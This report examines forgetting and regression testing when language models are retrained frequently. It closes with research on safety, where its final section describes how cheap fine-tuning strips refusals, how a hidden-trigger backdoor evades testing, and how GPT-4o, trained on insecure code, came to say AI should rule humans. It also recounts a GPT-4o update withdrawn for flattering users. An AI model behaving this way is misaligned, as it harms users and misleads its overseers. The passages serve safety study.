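Before a provider routinely updates a general assistant, it needs to know how much old ability the model loses with each update. Experiments since 2025 have measured this loss in small models, mostly over a handful of updates, and have found several ways to reduce it.

### Why new training damages old abilities

For each batch of data, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how the model's error (its loss) would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If g_new is the gradient for the new material and η is the size of the step, the loss on an old task changes by roughly

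ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Performance on the old task improves if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they conflict. After long training on the old task, g_old is close to zero and the loss is near a minimum, so almost any change to the weights raises it. The damage then grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them twice as far does about four times the harm.

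The original training mixed many kinds of text, so when a step hurt one ability, later examples soon corrected the weights. An update on new material alone lacks those examples, so the damage persists.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the model's last layer, where it was concentrated in the rows of weights for tokens that the new text rarely used. This layer has one row for every token in the vocabulary, which determines how readily the model predicts that token. Training strengthens the row of the token that came next and weakens the others, so if the new text is all Korean, the rows for most French word pieces are only ever weakened. A small change to the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. The models had between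 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Repairing the rows after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to work during training.

### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers usually test the model after each update on everything it has learned so far. In a hypothetical example, an assistant scores 70 on a general benchmark and then learns three skills, one per update.

| | General benchmark | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
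|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After learning A | 68 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| After learning B | 67 | 74 | 75 | 50 |
| After learning C | 63 | 70 | 69 | 85 |

Forgetting on a skill is the model's score just after learning it minus its score now. That is 10 points for A and 6 for B, an average of 8, leaving out C because the model has only just learned it. The general benchmark score fell by 7 points, or 2.3 per update.

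Papers report these losses in different ways. A fall from 70 to 63 may be reported as a loss of 7 points or of 10% of the original score. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25, a fall from 65 to 45 halves the model's margin over guessing.

### A thousand facts, one at a time

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using a batch of 64 paraphrases of one fact for each training step. This is close to how a model would learn from single remarks. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The last column below assumes that every fact removed the same share of the remaining score.

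| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score | Average loss per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 89% | 0.22% |
| LoRA | 71% | 0.12% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% | 0.012% |

No ordinary test would notice a loss of 0.2% after one fact, yet a thousand of them nearly erased the ability.

The method in the last row needs a model with a memory layer. In place of one feed-forward layer, this model has a table of a million slots, and each token looks up only the few slots that match it best. Lin and colleagues froze the rest of the model and updated just 500 slots per fact. They chose slots that the new fact used heavily and general text used rarely, with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

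score of a slot = (its share of lookups in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of general text used for comparison, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that received 2% of the lookups and was used in 10 of the general batches scores 0.09. One that received 5% but was used in 990 of them probably handles something basic like grammar. It scores only 0.0005, so training leaves it unchanged. When Lin and colleagues instead updated every slot the batch had used, the model forgot more.

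The sparse method also used a different optimiser from the other two, which could have made the comparison unfair. But with the same optimiser, full training learned less than the sparse method at every setting, and it forgot more whenever it learned anything. At one middling setting, it lost nearly two-thirds of its NaturalQuestions score and still knew fewer of the new facts than the sparse method did. A larger concern is that the model was poor at NaturalQuestions to begin with, apparently scoring about 0.14 out of 1 before full training, and a stronger model might behave differently.

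In a second test, the model trained on 1,824 paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, one at a time. It could learn the material equally well with all three methods, but it again forgot much less with the sparse method.

Even so, if the loss continued at 0.012% per fact, the model would lose 69% of its old score after 10,000 facts. A user who taught it ten facts a day would reach 10,000 facts in less than three years.

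Lin and colleagues added the memory layer before the original training, but few existing models have one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that are already trained and also reports little forgetting, whereas full finetuning made the models much worse at school mathematics.

Google has proposed a more ambitious change of architecture. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard model as having only two speeds, because attention adapts to every token while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Its "continuum memory system" adds blocks that update at speeds in between. The fast blocks soon forget, but the slow ones hold lasting knowledge, and the model can recover part of what it has forgotten. The test model, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns how to update itself. Gabe Goodhart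 of IBM told IBM Think, the company's magazine, that the results don't resolve forgetting, though spreading updates over several timescales can reduce interference. Such a model would also be harder to serve, because users can't share blocks that change during a session.

### LoRA's mixed record

Lin and colleagues trace LoRA's reputation for protecting old abilities to a 2024 study by Dan Biderman and others, which found that LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less. This seemed to be a simple tradeoff, in which a small adapter could change the model only a little, limiting both learning and forgetting.

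More recent results are less favourable to LoRA, which still lost 71% in the trivia experiment. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training. This may be because an adapter can change the model in only a few directions, so it may have to make larger changes in each to learn the same amount.

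Adapters leave the base model intact, an advantage that benchmark scores don't measure. Removing the adapter restores every old ability, and a server could skip the adapter for requests unrelated to its training. But this protects only the base model's original abilities. Nightly training can still overwrite what the adapter learned last month, and the base model has no copy of that.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

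Training method seems to matter more than the choice between LoRA and full training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on two models. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, learned mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters learned to pick up a can. Dozens of training runs with different settings made it possible to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised training reached the same skill only by losing old abilities.

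Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence, which measures how far the updated model's answers have moved from the original model's:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log[ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

Here, π₀ is the original model, π is the updated one, and the sum runs over all possible answers y to a question x. The formula compares how likely the two models are to give each answer, with more weight on answers the original model favoured. The result is zero if nothing has changed and large if the updated model has almost stopped giving answers that used to be common. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this value over questions from the new task.

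A hypothetical question with two correct answers shows why two equally good models can differ so much. The supervised examples all happen to use the second answer.

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 50% | 59% | 5% |
| Second correct answer | 30% | 36% | 90% |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.14 | 1.10 |

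Both updated models are right 95% of the time, but supervised training moved the model almost eight times as far from the original as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own good answers, so it mostly builds on what the model already does. Supervised training pulls the model towards answers from another source, even where its own were fine.

In a small image classifier, which allowed many variations to be run, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The distance the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure of distance. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

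Two further tests suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because its data is on-policy. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. In the image classifier, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its examples used the set of correct labels closest to what the original model tended to predict.

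This is encouraging for shared updates like Cursor's, which already rely on nearly on-policy data for other reasons. Developers could also monitor the KL divergence without any old data and stop an update when it passes a limit, although it doesn't show which abilities are getting worse.

### Learning from examples with less damage

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is poor at teaching facts. The adapters that Tan and colleagues trained with it stored none of the planted codes. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get on-policy data from written examples.

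The method uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student is given only a question and writes an answer. The teacher's prompt also includes a worked example. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gradually learns to answer as though the example were in its own prompt. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because training became unstable when they were copied directly from the student.

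The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 65.5 on six older benchmarks before training.

| New skill | Score before | Supervised: new skill | Supervised: old benchmarks | Self-distillation: new skill | Self-distillation: old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

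In all three cases, the model trained with self-distillation learned more than the supervised model and lost at most one point on average. When the three skills were taught one after another, the self-distilled model kept the earlier ones, while the supervised model lost each skill as it was trained on the next.

The averages hide some larger changes. After the chemistry training, the self-distilled model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, but its coding score rose from 65.8 to 68.9. A user might well notice a drop of 7.5 points in how often the model does what it's told, and a gain in coding would be little comfort. (Supervised training cut the same score to 35.3.)

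The method also works for teaching facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model got 89% of test questions entirely right, compared with 80% for supervised training and 91% for a model that had the right article in its prompt.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised training and four times as long. The added expense seems affordable because training costs little compared with serving. Self-distillation also works better with larger models. On chemistry, it scored below supervised training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points above it with 7 billion parameters and seven points above it with 14 billion, probably because larger models learn more from an example in the prompt.

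Shenfeld and colleagues used expert examples and left learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. This is a big gap for post-release learning because users' corrections are often vague and sometimes wrong. The student model can also pick up odd habits, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) links failures of related methods to "forking suppression", which seems to mean that a model stops exploring alternative lines of reasoning.

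### Repeated self-edits

A model could also write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a system called SEAL has Qwen2.5-7B read a passage, list its implications and train a LoRA adapter on the list. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to better answers. After one such update, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about a passage no longer in its context, up from 32.7%.

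The SEAL paper then applied eight self-edits in a row, each for a new passage, and retested the earlier passages after each edit. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. The standard errors were mostly 2 to 4 percentage points, too large to reliably estimate how much accuracy is lost per edit. SEAL had no protection against forgetting in this test, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as a judgment of self-editing.

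*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that evaluates each edit and rejects or scales down those that do too much damage. A gate can protect only the abilities it measures, and it could miss slow drift like Composer's if it compared each version only with the previous one.

### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes earlier material into each update so that its gradients can push back. The training program then minimises

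L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

where a larger λ protects old abilities more strongly. Developers hold their original training data and can take replay examples from it, but customers who tune someone else's model usually can't.

Marek and colleagues found that a model can generate its own replay data. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct writes text that resembles its original training data, such as an article about Cinderella or the start of a Python program. They trained this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips, and penalised any change in its predictions on the self-written text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

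Replaying another model's training data as ordinary training text made Llama forget more than no replay at all, probably because the substitute text was new to Llama. Using the same text to penalise changes in Llama's predictions worked well.

Self-written replay probably fails to protect some abilities. If only one training document in 100,000 was in some rare language, a few thousand samples will usually contain none of it, so the replay won't protect that language. Samples that look like web pages may also do little to preserve how an assistant behaves towards users, including its safety training.

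Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, until it had almost no capacity left, and it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A trillion-parameter model would need 17 quadrillion tokens to reach that ratio, far more text than any developer has, so frontier models should have capacity to spare. Small models for laptops may not, because some developers train them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. Laptops are the cheapest place to run a personal model, but the models that run on them may be among the hardest to keep training.

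Adding one batch of replay for every batch of new data, plus a pass through the original model to get its predictions, takes roughly 2.3 times the computation of training on the new data alone. Replay offsets some of this by allowing larger training steps. Without it, Marek and colleagues had to use small steps to limit forgetting, and halving the step size doubled the number of steps.

Replay takes more compute if it must also cover everything the model has learned since release. Lin and colleagues consider replay unscalable for this reason, and add that modern models go through several rounds of training, each needing its own replay data.

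### Accumulating updates or starting afresh

A provider can avoid accumulated forgetting by keeping the base model fixed, saving all the data, and training a new adapter from scratch for each update. Old and new data then appear in the same run, so training on each part can correct the damage from the others. SEAL gives some idea of how well this works. When the model trained on 200 passages in one run from the base model, it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, 3.2 points less than when it trained on a single passage.

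The drawback is that the provider trains on all the earlier data again every night. The training data grows from two days' worth on the second night to a full year's on the 365th. The table assumes that the user produces 10,000 tokens a day, that the provider makes one pass over the data, and that training costs $4.84 per million tokens, which is Tinker's price for training an adapter for Kimi K2.6.

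| Schedule over one year | Tokens trained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every night, on top of the last update | 3.65 million | $18 |
| Every month, from the base model | 24 million | $115 |
| Every week, from the base model | 97 million | $468 |
| Every night, from the base model | 668 million | $3,233 |

Extra passes or paraphrases would multiply the figures in every row. At these prices, retraining from the base model every night is too expensive for an individual, but a mixed schedule looks reasonable. The provider could add a small update every night and restart from the base model once a month, for about $133 a year. No more than about 30 updates would accumulate between restarts, and the next restart would remove a bad update if the provider deleted its data first.

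Fresh training still changes the base model's behaviour once, and training on a year of data may change it more than training on a day's. Fresh training also requires the provider to keep users' conversations, but the provider needs those anyway to rebuild the adapter when it retires the base model.

Starting afresh for each update suits self-distillation, which can reuse saved examples indefinitely because the student writes new answers in every run. Reinforcement learning from user reactions can't reuse old data this way, since it needs reactions to the current checkpoint. A shared model trained like Composer therefore has to build each update on the last, at least between major releases, and depends on replay and careful training to limit forgetting.

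### What is missing at frontier scale

The reliable experiments on forgetting used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and we found no trustworthy public measurement for a model above 100 billion. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports losses of 34 to 44 points on open models of 109 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters after training on two further tasks. These figures are too doubtful to use because the paper also gives before-and-after scores for closed models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never offered for fine-tuning on its self-serve platform.

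Evidence on long sequences of updates is just as scarce. The closest test is Lin and colleagues' work, which trained a small model on a thousand facts, but each fact was only a single training step. There appears to be no published test that follows a model through hundreds of full cycles of data collection, training and release. Cursor has probably run that many cycles, but it has published only the gains.

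Large models may forget less because they have more spare capacity and make better teachers for self-distillation. But most of them are mixture-of-experts models, where an update could also change which experts handle old material, and the small-model experiments provide little evidence about that. *RL's Razor* describes the link between KL divergence and forgetting as unknown at frontier scale.

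Better experiments may not be able to measure how much old ability a single update removes, because the acceptable loss is so small. A provider that updates its model every night and wants it to lose no more than 5% of an old ability in a year can allow a loss of about 0.014% per update. For a model that answers 65% of the questions correctly on a 10,000-question test, that is about one more wrong answer.

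## Regression testing: what Anthropic's 2025 quality failures show

No developer's release tests can reliably detect one more wrong answer in 10,000. In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needed weeks to recognise much larger losses in answer quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to faults in the software that runs the models. The models' weights had not changed, but a bad weight update could look much the same, with some users badly affected and an average loss too small for ordinary tests to distinguish from random variation.

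### Three faults at once

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread requests over its machines made this worse, and in the worst hour of August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

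On August 25, a configuration mistake on Anthropic's TPUs (Google's AI chips) began to give high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. English answers occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

At about the same time, Anthropic exposed an older bug in the compiler that translates its code into instructions for the TPUs. To choose the next token, the server used a shortcut that finds the most probable candidates without sorting all of them. For certain batch sizes, the bug made the shortcut return completely wrong candidates. A December 2024 workaround for a separate rounding problem had accidentally hidden the bug until engineers fixed the rounding problem properly and removed the workaround.

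| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from August 5; main fix September 4 | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | not published |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | not published |

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it had tried its changes on small groups first. It says the evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a syntax error, for example, usually sees the error message and fixes the mistake, so it still passes the test. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. And the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms,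 so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

Specific examples from users helped engineers separate the faults. The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on CPUs. They withdrew the change for Haiku 3.5, then for Opus 3 after noticing similar complaints. They also withdrew it for Sonnet 4, though they never reproduced the bug there.

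Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the production servers. In an earlier status report, it had said only that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). That was fair as an average, but it gave little idea of what a programmer stuck on the wrong server had experienced.

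### Later failures, including one in the weights

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent a month later. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected under 0.25% of sessions. Part of the decline occurred because more sessions had grown long enough for the model to summarise and clear its own context, which lowers its accuracy. Changes in use can therefore lower the quality measured on live traffic even when the model and servers stay the same.

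Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more faults, all in the Claude Code product rather than the model weights. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. A new instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. As Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it in both 2025 and 2026.

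OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of a regression in the weights. Training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so its rate was 78 times that of other responses. The habit then spread to responses without that personality, and some of the model's own text containing the word ended up in the training data for later models. No drop in test scores revealed the problem. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. A more harmful habit could presumably build up in the same way.

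Tests do catch some regressions. OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing found it worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI was already measuring that behaviour, but nobody had thought to measure how often models mentioned goblins.

### How many questions a test needs

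Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 89%. The developer wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and that catches the real fall 80% of the time (its statistical power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, each version has to answer this many independent questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1879 / 0.0001, or about 14,700 questions per version. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall of 0.1 points takes about 1.4 million.

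Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number. Most questions will have the same result for both, and only the changes matter. If a share b of the questions goes from right to wrong and a share c goes from wrong to right, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

When b is 3% and c is 2%, accuracy again falls by one point, but about 3,900 questions are enough. This paired comparison suits frequent updates because a small update should change few answers. It has no advantage if the two versions' results are unrelated, because b + c is then 18.8% and the formula gives 14,700 again.

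Some of an unchanged model's answers vary by chance from run to run. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems. Its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least three points. A paired test correctly detected no regression. But it would probably have missed many real regressions, because if 10% of results change from run to run, a paired test on 150 problems needs a drop of about seven points to reach 80% power.

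Choosing the questions carefully helps more. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) put 2,336 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model got about 97% of them right every time or wrong every time. The project kept 78 borderline questions as a panel and asks them every day. Over ten days, the standard error of a change is 1.8 points, so the panel should catch a fall of about five points. If only borderline questions get worse, that equals a fall of 0.17 points across the original 2,336 questions. Detecting a fall that small with randomly chosen questions would take several hundred thousand answers. The panel found no significant change in its first month, but it cannot detect new errors on questions the model used to get right every time.

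Choosing the right requests to test matters at least as much. Suppose the requests that Anthropic misrouted in early August failed 20% of the time instead of 10%. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall success would fall from 90% to 89.92%. Detecting the problem would take about 2.2 million randomly chosen requests per version, or about 200 if they all went to the affected servers. A weight update might instead cause failures mainly in one language, programming framework or personality setting, and the developer has to guess in advance which of these to test separately.

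### Failures too rare to see

Some failures, such as an agent deleting a user's files, matter even if they almost never happen. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes three million trials of the new version without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. At that rate, a service with 400 million requests a day, such as Cursor's Tab, would still have 400 failures a day.

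Three million short answers would cost only about $14,000, at 1,000 tokens each and the $4.68 per million output tokens that Tinker charges for Inkling. The larger problem is that the result applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Testing on three million tidy practice folders does little to predict how the model will behave for the one user whose folder contains a misleading file name.

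### What changes at 1,750 updates a year

A developer that releases a model every few months has time to investigate each suspicious result, but updating every five hours would mean about 1,750 updates a year. A metric with a 5% false-alarm rate would then produce about 88 false alarms a year. With 20 independent metrics, each with that rate, there would be about 1,750 false alarms, and roughly 64% of harmless updates would trigger at least one.

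A stricter threshold that cuts false alarms to one in 1,000 would leave fewer than two a year per metric, but the unpaired test would need about 32,000 questions instead of 14,700. AI agents could also do much of the investigation. OpenAI reports that agents built on Codex tracked more than 1,700 investigations into slowdowns and similar faults in ChatGPT in just over three months, and found the root cause of over 600. But delays are much easier to measure than bad answers, so the success rate for quality complaints would probably be lower.

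Losses too small to trigger an alarm are more dangerous. If each update lowers accuracy by 0.01 points, no affordable test will distinguish a new version from the one before it, but a year of updates will lower accuracy by 17.5 points. A gate like Cursor's could approve every update if it compared each version only with the previous one.

The remedy is to also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the checkpoint from the last major release. At 0.01 points per update, the gap to the reference reaches one point after 100 updates, or three weeks, when the 14,700-question test would have an 80% chance of catching it. Pooling results from several consecutive versions would help further. Comparing with the previous version is still useful because it catches sudden damage and shows which update caused it.

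Rerunning the old checkpoint on the current servers is better than relying on its stored scores. If both versions have got worse since the last test, the fault is probably in the serving software, as it was at Anthropic. If only the new version has got worse, the cause is its weights. The reference questions also have to stay out of the training data, which is harder when the model learns from user sessions, because users may paste the questions into them.

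### Rollouts, rollbacks and graders

Live traffic provides far more trials than any test set. In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Along the way it runs A/B tests, comparing users who have the new version with those who still have the old one. At Tab's volume, a 1% group would make about 170,000 requests in an hour. The effective sample is smaller because one user's requests tend to resemble each other, but the provider would still find out quickly if people were deleting more of the model's code. The servers can go back to the old weights automatically when the deletion rate, or a similar measure, crosses a preset limit.

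A/B tests are bad at catching faults that users like at first. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

These tests also miss faults that take longer to appear than the test lasts. Anthropic's routing error lasted 30 days before the main fix. In that time, a model updated every five hours would have gone through 144 more versions, each trained on top of the faulty one. The provider could restore the old checkpoint in minutes, but it would lose a month of learning, which it couldn't reproduce by training on the old reactions again.

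In April 2026, Anthropic promised "soak periods" for changes that might make its coding agent less capable, meaning that each change would run for a while before Anthropic released it more widely. A provider that updates its model every five hours would make about 34 updates during a one-week soak. It could perhaps combine soak periods with frequent updates by giving each update to a group of volunteers and giving everyone else a checkpoint that the volunteers have used for a week without problems. The model would then learn more slowly, since a smaller group produces less data for each training step.

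Many answers aren't simply right or wrong, and people are too slow to judge thousands of them every five hours. A model-based grader, a language model with scoring instructions, can do it cheaply. Biases that affect two versions equally largely cancel out when the grader compares them. But if an update has taught the model to sound more confident and the grader gives confident answers higher scores, the score will rise even if the answers are no better. Adding graders helps less than one might expect because models often make the same mistakes. Tech Trenches cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. It also cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes. The grader should also stay fixed so that scores from different months are comparable.

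### One shared model or a million adapters

This testing is affordable for a shared model. A paired test with 3,900 answers of 1,000 tokens each costs about $18 at Tinker's price for Inkling, or $32,000 a year for an update every five hours. Agent tasks cost more. A Composer 2.5 task cost $0.44 in The Batch's comparison. At that price, 3,900 tasks would cost about $1,700 per update and $3 million a year, or $3 per user per year for a company with a million users.

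If each of those million users had an adapter that changed every night, the same $18 test would cost nearly $6,700 per user each year. One night's test would cost as much as a year of nightly training at the prices used earlier. A 5% false-alarm rate would also block 50,000 harmless adapters every night. A/B tests would help little, because one person makes too few requests for them to detect anything except a severe drop in quality.

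An organisation can spread the cost of testing across its staff. A firm with 300 staff that updates its adapter weekly would pay about $950 a year, or $3 per person, for the $18 test. It probably doesn't have 3,900 good questions about its own work, but it could use public questions to check the old abilities and a few hundred of its own to check the new ones.

For individual users, a provider could test the training procedure instead of every adapter. If it fully tested 3,000 randomly chosen adapters and found none broken, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all adapters were broken. This would cost about $55,000. Up to 1,000 users could still have broken adapters, and the provider wouldn't know which users. The provider could also switch the adapters off for a random 1% of requests and compare the results to see whether the adapters help on average.

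A short test for every adapter could catch the worst failures. About 100 questions are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%. Running the full set would cost $0.47, or $24 a year for an adapter that changed weekly.

Limiting how far an adapter may change the model costs even less. The provider could measure the KL divergence between the base and adapted models on a fixed set of ordinary prompts, and reject or shrink any update that exceeds a limit. This needs no correct answers or grader. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on questions from the new task, so a limit based on ordinary prompts would need its own validation. The limit should apply to the total distance from the base model, because a limit on each night's change would let small changes add up.

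Such a limit would also stop some useful learning, and it could miss a narrow fault on a subject the prompts don't cover. Letting users restore an earlier adapter would help with faults they can see, such as an irritating tone, but few would notice if answers to their medical questions became slightly less accurate.

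## Safety review: weeks of evaluation against hours of retraining

The same weights store a model's knowledge and its safety training, so updating them can damage the safety training. Developers spend weeks reviewing a new model before they release it. If they retrain it every few hours after that, they need a reason to believe the review's findings still apply to the version people are using.

### How little training it takes to weaken refusals

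In the best-known demonstration, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and gave it 330 harmful requests before and after. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Training on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of answers scoring 5, the most harmful, from 1.8% to 88.8%. With Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, ten examples and five training steps raised that share from 0.3% to 50%.

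Ordinary training data did less damage, but it matters more for post-release learning. The table gives the rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with the best result achieved by mixing safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.

| Training data | Before | After | Best result with safety examples |
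|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% |
| 10 harmful examples in disguise | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, everyday instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| Dolly, everyday instructions | 4.5% | 23.9% | not tested |

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of harmless requests and answers, probably fairly similar to what a provider would collect from its users. Safety examples also helped least on Alpaca. With 500 of them, the rate was still more than three times its starting value, and 1,000 worked no better.

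Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which is a concern for adapters trained on one person's data. The damage also varied by topic, and requests about malware and fraud were among the worst affected, so an average refusal score could hide a serious loss in one area.

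Screening the training data offers limited protection. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions. GPT-4 flagged all 100, but neither it nor any other filter caught the disguised examples, and Alpaca contains nothing to flag. Testing the finished model, as OpenAI later did with its customers' fine-tuned models, catches more, but it can miss harmful behavior that depends on a hidden trigger. A model that Qi and colleagues trained to behave this way gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger.

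These models are old and developers have had three years to improve their defences, so the exact rates are out of date. The mechanism still applies to any model whose safety training is stored in weights that later training can change.

### When narrow training spreads

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time when asked a set of questions unrelated to code. It said, for example, that AI should rule over humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as how to write insecure code.

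*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas emergent misalignment can affect people who asked for nothing harmful. Researchers have proposed several explanations for emergent misalignment, including a latent "misaligned persona" that the training strengthens, but their setups differ too much for anyone to test these explanations against each other yet.

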